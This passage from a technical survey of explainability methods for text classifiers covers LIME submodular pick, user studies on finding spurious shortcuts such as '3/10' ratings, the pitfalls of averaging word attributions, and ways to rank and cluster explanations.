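Low confidence is also a poor guide to which predictions to review. Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, compared models' confidence with human judgements of about 8,000 correct predictions. A prediction counted as untrustworthy, roughly, if its most strongly highlighted words had little to do with the predicted class. Depending on the collection, 2% to 29% of predictions with confidence above 0.8 were untrustworthy, while 51% to 92% of the less confident ones were trustworthy. These judgements measure plausibility, so some of the odd words may have been errors in the highlights rather than words the model relied on. Still, a developer who reviews only low-confidence predictions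 will miss cases where the model is confident for a bad reason, as it may well be when a review contains "3/10".

### LIME's submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, a method that looks for a small set of texts whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible. The number of texts is a budget $B$, which represents the reader's time and patience.

A program first explains every text in the collection. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the score of word $j$ in text $i$, or zero if the word isn't in that explanation. The importance of a word across the collection is

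$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

The coverage of a set of texts $V$ is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

Finding the best set of $B$ texts is too slow for large collections. The program instead adds the text that increases coverage most, one at a time, until it has $B$ texts. This greedy procedure always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

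Suppose there are four reviews and every highlighted word scores 1. Two reviews have "boring" and "dull", a third has "boring" and "awful", and the fourth has "3" and "10", from its rating. The importance of "boring" is √3, or 1.73, that of "dull" is √2, or 1.41, and that of each other word is 1. With a budget of two reviews, the program first picks one of the "boring" and "dull" reviews, which covers 3.14. The other one would then add nothing and the "awful" review would add 1, so the program picks the review with the rating, which adds 2. Choosing two reviews at random would include it only half the time.

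The square root helps rare words, since a word that is 16 times as common counts only four times as much. But because the method avoids repetition, a reader may see a rating once and never learn that thousands of reviews have one. The picked texts also can't be used to estimate how common a pattern is. Explaining 25,000 reviews with LIME at 5,000 runs each takes 125 million runs, though gradient scores would need much less computation.

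Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on their classifier of Christian and atheist newsgroup posts and on a second version, which they trained after removing many of the misleading words by hand. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). In each condition, 100 crowd workers saw both models' explanations of six documents, with six words in each explanation, and chose the model they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and more did so when submodular pick had selected the documents than when they were selected at random.

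In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete. Ten workers each saw ten explanations, and the researchers retrained a separate model for each worker without the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then reviewed each model, and a third round followed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, workers had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. Accuracy on the web pages rose with both methods, but more with submodular pick.

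Ten explanations were enough partly because the faults were so common. There is a 92% chance that at least one of ten random posts contains "Posting", and anyone can see that the word has nothing to do with atheism. A subtler fault that affected 1% of texts in a modern model would be much harder to find.

### Faults nobody has described in advance

The best-known evidence that explanations expose unexpected faults comes from a study of photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue for the model. Afterwards, 25 did. But the students saw only ten photos, including a misclassified wolf without snow and a misclassified husky with snow, which made the fault easier to spot than it would be in the samples most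 developers see.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test, also on images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs to train models to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

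| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Highlights helped a little, lowering the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but a 3 is not a clear rejection. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the model. Those scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named, such as stripes, so someone must already suspect that the concept matters.

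Adebayo and colleagues also found that when an X-ray contained a tag, highlights often marked it even if the model didn't rely on it. They therefore recommend using highlights to check a suspected shortcut, on inputs that contain it and for the class it is supposed to predict.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. Using two collections of computer-drawn shapes, they trained 100 models that relied on each kind of shortcut and 100 that didn't. A program learned to tell the two groups apart from the explanations of 70 models in each group, and they tested it on the remaining 30 in each. Its accuracy is the divergence score, and guessing gives 0.5. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection and at least 0.98 on the other. On the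 second collection, the program succeeded even with images that had no shortcut and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

This counters the claim that the explanations lack information, but it doesn't help a developer much. The program learned from 140 models whose faults the researchers knew, while a developer has one model and doesn't know what is wrong with it.

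### People debugging text classifiers

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* reports a smaller test of the same kind on text. The researchers planted shortcuts in IMDB reviews, using six neutral adjectives, six common first names or gendered pronouns. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each did three tasks, one for each type of explanation. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews and could try their own texts on the model.

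| Explanation | Share of planted shortcuts found | Texts tried on the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with highlights | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

With ordinary highlights, these readers missed two-thirds of the shortcuts, even though they knew to look for words linked to sentiment and the model's mistakes came from test reviews where that link did not hold. Most people who saw only influential training reviews gave up early. Nine participants are too few for precise comparisons, but the low success rate suggests that reading ten reviews is an unreliable way to find a rare fault.

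Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether people retain what they learn from highlights. Participants edited hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence in its prediction that each review was genuine or fake, without changing the guest's opinion of the hotel. One group saw highlights on 20 training reviews but not on 10 test reviews, and another group never saw them. With a simple linear model, the first group reversed 37% of the model's predictions on the training reviews, compared with 8% for the second. On the test reviews, the groups reversed 16% and 15%. Some knowledge carried over, since the first group lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on the test reviews and the second by 5.9.

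With a BERT classifier, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients highlights helped people on the test reviews. Information from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. This included a general list of the words with the largest weights. So people could use general information about the model when they were given it, but they didn't work it out from the highlights in individual reviews.

The older debugging studies had more encouraging results, but mostly on easier cases. Of the 15 that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni survey, five used 20Newsgroups, which has obvious faults. Only two studied BERT or a similar model, and four replaced the people with a simulation. Lee and colleagues also simulated the people when they measured accuracy. In their tool, a user clicks on words that deserve more or less weight, and the program retrains the model so that its attribution scores match. Retraining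 with words that people had marked earlier for another purpose raised accuracy from 82.0% to 94.5% on film reviews from a different source. For hate speech, the simulated user marked the names of social groups as words to ignore. Accuracy on one outside collection then ranged from 59.3% to 67.9% depending on the settings, compared with 64.5% before. These results show what a model can do with good corrections, but not whether people reading highlights would supply them.

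Corrections from real people are incomplete. According to research that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite, people comment on the few words that differ most from what they expected and ignore the others, so they may miss an actor's name that looks harmless. People are also bad at adjusting scores by the right amount. Corrections that each improve one prediction can together make the model worse overall, so a team should measure accuracy on separate texts after every round.

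### What happens in a long session

Five hours of reading explanations is less than ten times as informative as half an hour, partly because readers forget. Arora and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people studied 16 explained examples and then predicted the model's output on new ones. None of the five types of explanation clearly helped with text, and participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. Readers' standards also shift. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, importance ratings gradually rose over 150 sentences. Fatigue presumably makes people look less carefully too, so they may overlook a word in the four-hundredth text that they would have noted in the tenth.

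Early examples can mislead readers more than late ones, because they give the reader something to look for. Suppose the first two reviews with an actor's name are both negative, and the name is dark red in each. The reader may then notice every case that fits this pattern and skip over the ones that don't. Ebert and colleagues' warning about false generalisations applies even if the full sample is representative, since the reader may generalise after two texts.

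Coincidences make this worse. Suppose 40 words that the model hardly uses each appear in the highlights of three texts, and half of all predictions are positive. For each word, the chance that all three predictions are the same is one in four, so about ten of the 40 words will look like perfect clues to one class. Confirming a pattern therefore requires different texts from the ones that suggested it.

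### A review protocol

A developer can avoid much of this by reading explanations only to form suspicions, then testing those suspicions in other ways. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a procedure of this kind, using language models to propose the patterns and edit the texts. A person can follow the same steps with film reviews.

1. **Read for suspicions.** Take 60 random reviews, which give a 95% chance of meeting any pattern that occurs in 5% of texts, and a separate batch of mistakes. Read in short sessions and write down each suspicion immediately.
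2. **State the hypothesis so that it can fail.** For example: "A rating of 4 or lower makes the model predict 'negative' more often, whatever else the review says."
3. **Write a rule that a program can run.** A search for a number followed by "/10" or "out of 10" can count the pattern in all 25,000 reviews in seconds. Check some of the matches by hand, because "we left after 3 out of 10 episodes" isn't a rating.
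4. **Fix the sample size and record every case.** Draw 100 new reviews that match the rule. For each one, note the label, the prediction and whether the rating is among the top five words. A sample of 100 gives any percentage to within about ten points.
5. **Compare cases where the pattern and the label disagree.** Find positive reviews that contain a low rating, and see whether the model calls them negative more often than it does other positive reviews.
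6. **Edit the texts.** Remove or change the rating, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. Make a similar change to an unrelated word as a control.

The last step is necessary because a pattern can predict the label without influencing the model. Ravuru and Srivastava give the example of "never" in a collection of sentence pairs, where the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. A model trained on those pairs may or may not have learned this. Their test measures the change in the probability of the suspected class $y$ when an edit turns text $x_j$ into $x_j'$:

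$$\Delta_j = p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)$$

If removing the pattern lowers the probability on average by more than chance would explain, the model relies on it. The test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data.

The kind of edit matters as much as the number of texts. In the 100 IMDB reviews with ratings, deleting the rating reversed 9% of predictions, inverting it (from 1 to 9, for example) reversed 34%, and setting it to the opposite extreme reversed 38%. A developer who had only deleted ratings might have concluded that they had little effect on the predictions.

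Editing can also test patterns that no highlight would show. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* examined a model that answers yes-or-no questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording these as "Is X and Y the same?" changed 10% of the answers, though it should have changed none. Asking "Is X different from Y?" reversed only 23% of them, when it should have reversed them all. The model apparently responded to the form of the question in a way that didn't match its meaning.

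A negative result applies only to the patterns and edits that someone tried. For sentiment classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure confirmed none of its candidate patterns, even though ratings clearly affect the predictions of some models trained on IMDB. Their procedure removes patterns but doesn't reverse them, so it could miss a model that predicts well without a rating but makes errors when the rating is misleading.

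## Why many word scores do not add up to a picture of the model

A program can score every word in all 25,000 IMDB reviews, far more than a developer could read. Averaging each word's scores across the reviews produces a list that describes some models accurately but fails to describe many others, even if every score is faithful.

### The same word with opposite scores

We can give the toy model a third word, "bad":

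$$v = -0.5\cdot\text{not} + 2\cdot\text{good} - 3\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{good} - 2\cdot\text{bad} + 3.5\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{bad}$$

"Bad" alone scores −2, and "not bad" scores −0.5 − 2 + 3.5 = +1.0, so the model handles both negations correctly. In "not bad", the word "not" changes the score by −0.5 if it is added before "bad" and by +3.0 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, +1.25, which leaves −0.25 for "bad".

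| Text | Model's score | Shapley value of "not" | Shapley value of the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| not bad | +1.0 | +1.25 | −0.25 |

Over these two texts, "not" has an average score of −0.375. A developer would take it for a mildly negative word, although removing it reverses the prediction in both texts. Averaging the sizes of the scores without their signs gives 1.625, which correctly shows that "not" matters a lot but loses the direction. A developer could not tell from either number that, in this model, "not" reverses the effect of the next word.

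The average word scores can't even reproduce the model's predictions for the texts they came from. Adding them gives −0.375 + 0.5 = +0.125 for "not good" and −0.375 − 0.25 = −0.625 for "not bad", both with the wrong sign.

The average also depends on what the collection contains. With five copies of "not good" and eight of "not bad", the average score for "not" is zero, even though the model hasn't changed.

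Real models behave in the same way. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses LIME to explain two predictions of an LSTM. "Not" counted as positive in a sentence with "not bad" and as negative in one with "not good". The paper calls this problem, which anchors are meant to solve, unclear coverage. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods score both "never" and "fails" as positive. Including those scores in an average would make "fails" look like praise.

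Scoring each interaction separately, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* does, removes some of the contradiction. "Not" then gets −0.5 in both toy texts, and the pairs get −3 and +3.5. Kang and colleagues search for the few combinations that matter in texts of up to about 1,000 words. Including these combinations improved predictions of the model's output on masked texts by up to 20%, but a long text takes tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the finding that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too.

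But a summary then needs a row for each combination, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs. "Not good", "not bad" and "not funny" would be separate rows, and the reader would still have to work out the rule that connects them.

### Texts have no shared columns

Averaging makes more sense for data in a table. Every passenger on the Titanic, for example, has an age and a ticket class, so an average score for either has a clear meaning. *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019) explains a prediction by combining the scores of the ten training cases that influenced it most. For one network trained on the Titanic data, the combined scores recovered 88% of the features that a decision tree used, compared with 63% for Integrated Gradients alone. The tree is a different model from the network, so this is only weak evidence of faithfulness.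 The paper leaves text to future work.

Scores from different reviews can't be meaningfully combined by word position, because the third word of one review has nothing to do with the third word of another. A program can instead make a column for each word in the vocabulary, but most columns will be empty for any given review. If the program fills the gaps with zeros, an absent word looks the same as one that is present but irrelevant. A word that occurs three times has three scores for one cell. A single column can also mix different meanings, because "cheap" may be praise for a shoe's price or a complaint about its stitching.

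Scores from different texts are also on different scales. Suppose a ten-word review and a 200-word review both raise the probability of "negative" from 0.50 to 0.95. If a method's scores add up to that change, the average word gets 0.045 in the short review and about 0.002 in the long one. A word's score therefore depends partly on how long the text is.

Ebert and colleagues rescale each text's scores before combining them. This makes long and short reviews comparable, but it hides how weak the evidence is in some reviews, just as setting the colour scale separately for each text does.

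### What a word list leaves out

"Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words. The toy model gives both a score of zero because its score depends only on which words are present. A real model can use word order, but a list of its average word scores doesn't show how.

Models can even learn to use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a clue to the answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model that correctly answered "Where is Paris located?" also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. That answer could come from a learned association between Paris and France, but a controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that models use the grammatical pattern.

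Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The version with seven billion weights completed 92% of facts correctly when the pattern matched the subject, but only 51% when the pattern came from another subject. When the pattern matched but key words were replaced with their opposites, accuracy was still 90%. With random words in the same pattern, accuracy fell to 22%, so the pattern wasn't enough on its own. A list of word scores has no entry for such a pattern, because many different words can fill it.

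Ebert and colleagues name several other things that their summaries of word scores can't detect:

- **Position.** A model might use only the last sentence of a review. The list would show common closing words such as "recommend" but not that the model ignored the same words earlier on.
- **Length.** If a model tends to call long reviews positive, no particular word is responsible.
- **Parts of the input.** A model that should compare two sentences may look only at the second. Once a program pools the scores from both, nobody can see where the high ones came from.

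Word scores also do not show relations between parts of the input, such as how many words two sentences share. A model that relies on this overlap might conclude that "the dog chased the cat" follows from "the cat chased the dog".

A developer can add a column for any of these, such as the share of the total score that falls in the last sentence. But they have to think of it first, and a summary is appealing largely because it might reveal a pattern nobody suspected.

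### One concept in many words

A model may also rely on a concept that many words express. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, illustrate this with restaurant reviews. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may call "The Thai steak is overdressed and underwhelming" positive, even if "Thai steak" never appeared in training. They suggest this happens because the model represents related words by similar numbers, so what it learns about "burgers" carries over to "steak".

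To measure the effect of a concept $c$, they compare the model's accuracy on texts with and without it, separately for positive and negative labels:

$$\text{Bias}(c) = \big(A^{+}_{\text{with } c} - A^{+}_{\text{without } c}\big) - \big(A^{-}_{\text{with } c} - A^{-}_{\text{without } c}\big)$$

$A^{+}$ is accuracy on positive texts and $A^{-}$ is accuracy on negative ones. A result near zero means the concept doesn't push the model towards either class. For DistilBERT trained on ordinary IMDB reviews, the bias was 12.1 percentage points for music, 3.7 for acting and 2.5 for comedy. Reviews that mention music may differ in other ways, so the measure doesn't prove that the concept itself caused the bias. But removing training texts so that each concept appeared with only one class moved the bias in the expected direction for every concept tested in film and shoe reviews except music, five of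 the six.

A word list splits such a concept into many small entries. In the shoe reviews, the words most closely associated with colour included "camel", "taupe", "teal" and "champagne". Suppose a concept occurs in 20% of texts, and each of those texts expresses it with one of 200 equally common words. Each word appears in 0.1% of texts, or two or three times in a sample of 2,500. The sample therefore provides very little evidence about any single word, even though the concept may affect one prediction in five.

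### Is the general question harder to compute?

Whether explaining a whole model takes more computation than explaining one prediction depends on the question asked and on the type of model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved this in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* for exact explanations of models whose inputs are each either present or absent.

The central idea is a sufficient set of inputs. A set is sufficient for one case if fixing its inputs guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A globally sufficient set does this for every possible case. An input is redundant if dropping it from a sufficient set never makes the set insufficient, and necessary if dropping it always does. The last question is what share of the other inputs' possible values would leave the prediction unchanged.

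The table compares the two versions of each question. "Easy" means a method exists whose running time grows only moderately with the number of inputs. For the hard questions, no such method exists unless a standard assumption of computer science, such as P ≠ NP, is false.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Global harder | Both easy | Equally hard |
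| What is the size of the smallest sufficient set? | Global harder | Local harder | Local harder |
| Is this input redundant? | Equally hard | Local harder | Local harder |
| Is this input necessary? | Both easy | Both easy | Global harder |
| What share of changes keep the prediction? | Equally hard | Both easy | Equally hard |

The global version is harder in only three of the 15 combinations, and the local version is harder in four. For a linear model, explaining one text is simple because a program can rank the words by how much they contribute and keep the top ones until the rest can't reverse the prediction. For the global version, it has to check whether any combination of the kept words brings the total so close to the cut-off that an omitted word could change the prediction, which can mean searching a huge number of combinations.

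For neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is easier for the whole model than for a single prediction, because the whole model has exactly one minimal set, while a single prediction can have exponentially many. But that one set may be useless, because it contains every input that ever makes a difference, which for a text model could be nearly the whole vocabulary. In the toy model, the set is "not", "good" and "bad", which doesn't show how the words work together.

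Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relaxed the requirement so that the set has to preserve the prediction only with a chosen probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. For any model that runs reasonably fast, a program can then find a global set from which no input can be removed without breaking this requirement. The program starts with all the inputs and repeatedly drops the one that matters least. This works because adding an input to the set never lowers the average probability.

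For a single prediction, fixing one more input can lower the probability that the prediction stays the same. Suppose that "not" and "bad" each occur independently in 10% of texts, and we want to explain why the toy model doesn't class "not bad" as negative. With neither word fixed, 82% of texts get the same prediction as "not bad", mostly because they contain neither word. Fixing "bad" lowers this to 10%, and fixing "not" as well raises it to 100%. A search that changes one word at a time can therefore stop at the wrong set of words. The local problem also remains hard when the model is a neural network.

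These results rule out computational difficulty as a general objection to global explanations. They are of little practical help with text, because they assume a fixed set of inputs, which texts don't have. If the inputs were the 30,000 words of a vocabulary, the greedy search could also take hundreds of millions of steps, each requiring an average over the dataset.

### When the scores do add up

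Averaging word scores works if a model has no interactions. Without its two interaction terms, the toy model would give each word the same score in every text. Each word's average would then be its weight in the model, and adding up the averages for the words in a new text would give that text's exact score.

Even then, some general questions are hard to answer. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that compute a separate function of each input and add up the results. When each input has only a few possible values, a program can quickly compute the Shapley values of the model's numerical score, but checking whether an input could ever change the final class remains hard.

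A word list can also be enough for a model with interactions if the model reacts to certain words in almost any context. Ebert and colleagues took the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments and inserted them one at a time, at random positions, into 10,000 harmless comments. The probability of "toxic" rose by 0.41 on average, compared with only 0.06 for a list of identity terms that earlier researchers had compiled. Because the surrounding comments were random, this is good evidence that the listed words have this effect in most contexts. Such a list is useful to a developer looking for single-word shortcuts, even though it misses negation.

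### Predicting new texts

A practical way to test any summary is to have someone use it to predict what the model will do with texts they haven't seen. With the averaged scores for the extended toy model, they would be right about "good" and "bad" but wrong about "not good" and "not bad", so their accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran this kind of test with 26 students. In one part, the students predicted how a model would answer new questions about two pictures, and could say "I don't know". The table gives the share of questions they answered and the share of those answers that were right.

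| Explanation shown | First picture: answered, right | Second picture: answered, right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8%, 61.5% | 30.8%, 68.4% |
| LIME | 71.5%, 57.5% | 54.2%, 76.3% |
| Anchor | 31.9%, 93.0% | 27.3%, 98.9% |

Word scores made the students much more willing to predict, but for the first picture they were right slightly less often than with no explanation. Anchors made them more cautious and far more accurate, because a rule includes the conditions under which it applies.

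A second explanation didn't always help either. When students predicted a model's decisions about which released prisoners would be rearrested, their accuracy fell from 98.1% after one LIME explanation to 72.9% after two. With anchors, accuracy stayed above 95%, and the share of cases they answered rose from 24.6% to 45.4%. The exact figures are uncertain because only about half the students saw each type of explanation for a given task.

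In such a test, someone who judges every film review correctly will match a model with 93% accuracy 93% of the time, without knowing anything about how the model works. The test should therefore include many texts on which the model and a sensible reader might disagree, such as a glowing review that ends with "3/10".

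## Summarising many explanations

Averaging word scores loses the context that many of them depend on, but a developer with 25,000 reviews still needs a summary. The simplest is a ranked list of words. More elaborate summaries group texts with similar highlights, or keep separate lists for different parts of the model or different types of sentence.

### Ranking words

Mor and colleagues compared several formulas for ranking words by how often they are anchors. In their version, an anchor is a single word that nearly guarantees the model's prediction for a text. For each word, they counted the occurrences that are anchors, $A^+$, and those that aren't, $A^-$, across all the texts that the model put in one class.

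Two simple formulas use these counts directly:

$$G_{\text{root}} = \sqrt{A^+} \qquad\qquad G_{\text{average}} = \frac{A^+}{A^+ + A^-}$$

Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the words, so it makes a difference only if a program then combines the scores, as LIME's submodular pick does. Counts favour frequent words because the search for anchors makes occasional mistakes, and "the" occurs so often that these mistakes add up to a high count. The average per occurrence favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the maximum score of 1.

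Entropy weighting lowers the score of words that are anchors for several classes:

$$G_{\text{entropy}} = \left(1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right)\sqrt{A^+}, \qquad H_w = -\sum_c h_c \log h_c$$

Here $h_c$ is class $c$'s share of the word's square-root scores. The entropy $H_w$ is zero if the word is an anchor for only one class and highest if it is an anchor equally often for all classes. $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. The weighting should remove words like "the", which don't indicate any particular class. But Mor and colleagues found that most words are anchors for at most one class, so the weighting usually changes little.

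Their own formula assumes that only a share $\alpha$ of the anchors are genuine. The rest are ordinary words that the search picked by mistake, so they should follow the same frequencies as the words that aren't anchors. The most likely frequencies of the genuine anchors are then

$$G_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+}{\sum A^+} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)\frac{A^-}{\sum A^-}$$

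The sums run over all words. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which Mor and colleagues use, a word's score is twice its share of all anchors minus its share of all other occurrences. With $\alpha = 1$, the second term disappears and the formula ranks words by their counts.

Suppose the texts in the negative class contain 1,000 anchors and 50,000 other word occurrences. "The" is an anchor equally often in both classes, while "awful" and "narrower" are never anchors in the positive class.

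| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | Square root | Average | Entropy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 4,900 | 10.0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.102 |
| awful | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 0.160 |
| narrower | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.002 |

The square root puts "the" first and the average puts "narrower" first. The other two formulas put "awful" first, although the probabilistic score still ranks "the" well above "narrower".

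Real lists look similar. For toy reviews that a model classified as not spam, the square-root list begins with "not", "but", "it" and "the". The average list includes "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The probabilistic list begins with "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke" and "small", with "it" sixth.

A developer could delete common function words from the list, as Mor and colleagues do in some experiments to save time. The list for these reviews then begins "small", "broke", "disappointed". It is easier to read, but it no longer includes the two highest-scoring words, "not" and "but".

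### What the top words do

Mor and colleagues tested each list by deleting its top words from the texts one by one and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The average list did worst, presumably because few texts contain its rare words. The probability fell fastest at first with the probabilistic list, but the square-root and entropy lists did about as well overall. The main argument for the probabilistic formula is therefore that its lists are more useful to read, which is the researchers' own judgement.

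They also wrote short sentences containing a top word and added each one to every text of the opposite class. Then they replaced the top word with a similar word, or left it out, and repeated the test.

| Added sentence | Fall in accuracy with the top word | Fall with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "It is just a **small** (usual) item." | 60% | 8% |
| "That game's theme is **love** (animals)." | 44% | 6% |
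| "People should **support** (back) others more." | 62% | 1% |
| "The pandemic affected **crude** (no word) oil prices." | 57% | 7% |

These are large effects for a single word, and the comparison with a similar sentence shows that the extra text alone didn't cause them. The result for "crude" is the most useful to a developer, who wouldn't expect that word to decide the sentiment of a tweet about the coronavirus. But the paper gives results for only eight hand-written sentences, so the effect of a typical top word may be smaller.

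The main obstacle to using anchors for summaries is time. Even with the improved code, 10,000 documents took over an hour. Further shortcuts made the search up to 30 times faster. The program keeps a provisional list of the top 20 words and skips any word that couldn't enter it even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, which saves 30% to 40% of the time. It also chooses replacement words from 50 candidates instead of 500, and requires less certainty about each anchor because single mistakes matter less in a total. The lists from the faster search shared about 80% of their words with the full ones. A developer can also watch the provisional list and end the search once the list stops changing.

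Mor and colleagues used only texts of up to 200 characters, because longer ones gave fewer anchors and less meaningful results. Their method therefore suits tweets and short product reviews better than film reviews, most of which are much longer.

### Grouping texts by their highlights

A single list can't show which words tend to be important together. Ebert and colleagues therefore group texts whose highlights are similar. For film reviews, their procedure has five steps:

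1. Score every token with Grad-L2, the length of the gradient.
2. Turn each review into a vector with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary. An entry holds the token's highest score in that review, or zero if the token is absent.
3. Keep the five largest entries and set the others to zero.
4. Divide the vector by its length, so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.
5. Sort the vectors into clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

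Suppose the top scores in a review are 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "/", 0.5 for "10", 0.2 for "dull" and 0.1 for "plot". Dividing each score by the vector's length, 0.87, gives 0.69, 0.35, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.12. Another review has the same scores for "4", "/", "10" and two other words. Because the two reviews share "/" and "10", the distance between their scaled vectors is 1.05, compared with 1.41 for two reviews with no top words in common. Reviews with different ratings can therefore end up in the same cluster.

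Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 IMDB reviews that their BERT model had classified as negative and sorted them into five clusters.

| Share of reviews | Tokens with the highest average scores |
|---|---|
| 71% | terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull |
| 8% | worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible |
| 8% | bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend |
| 6% | awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible |
| 5% | 10, 4, 3, /, 2 |

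The last cluster stands out because digits look so different from the other words, and a developer has to read only 25 tokens to find it. Numeric ratings appeared in 98% of its reviews. The other four clusters contain little more than ordinary words of criticism. A shortcut involving an actor's name might not form its own cluster, or might go unnoticed in a list of adjectives.

The cluster included half of the 245 sampled reviews that contained a rating. Most of the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens, so they were spread across the other clusters. The size of a cluster is therefore a poor estimate of how common a pattern is. Once a reader suspects a pattern from the cluster, a text search can accurately count the reviews with ratings.

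For comparison, Ebert and colleagues also clustered the reviews using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a class than it would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

In the best PMI cluster, only 12% of reviews had a rating, hardly more than the 10% in the whole sample. The digit "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its PMI is low. Clustering by BERT's internal encoding of each review also gave 12%. Yet both that encoding and the highlights had worked perfectly in an earlier test with a planted two-symbol shortcut. This suggests that the planted shortcut was too easy to find for the test to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

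The attribution method mattered much more than the number of clusters. With 20 clusters instead of five, the best cluster still had a precision of 98% and covered 47% of the ratings. With Integrated Gradients instead of Grad-L2, precision fell to 13%. A team with a different kind of model would therefore need to find a reliable attribution method before trying this.

### Finding out what the model reacts to

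Ebert and colleagues also used the vectors to study a model that detects toxic comments. They averaged each token's entries over all toxic training comments and took the ten tokens with the highest averages. In the insertion test described earlier, these words raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for the ten words with the highest PMI. Masking the words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34 for these words and 0.22 for the PMI words.

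The two lists share five words, so the whole gap comes from the other five, which must differ by about 0.2 on average. The list from the averaged scores has common insults such as "stupid" and "idiot" where the PMI list has words such as "nipple" and "lick", which are rarer and less reliably offensive. This result supports using the model's scores instead of word statistics alone, although most developers would already expect the model to react to "idiot".

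Maps of the vectors, drawn with a program called t-SNE, gave more specific information. Each text is a dot, and similar texts are close together. On a map of 487 comments containing "gay", some groups of harmless comments also had "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT" among their top tokens. The model had apparently learned that comments discussing sexual orientation in neutral terms are usually harmless. A team that wants to add harmless training comments containing "gay" should therefore choose ones from other contexts.

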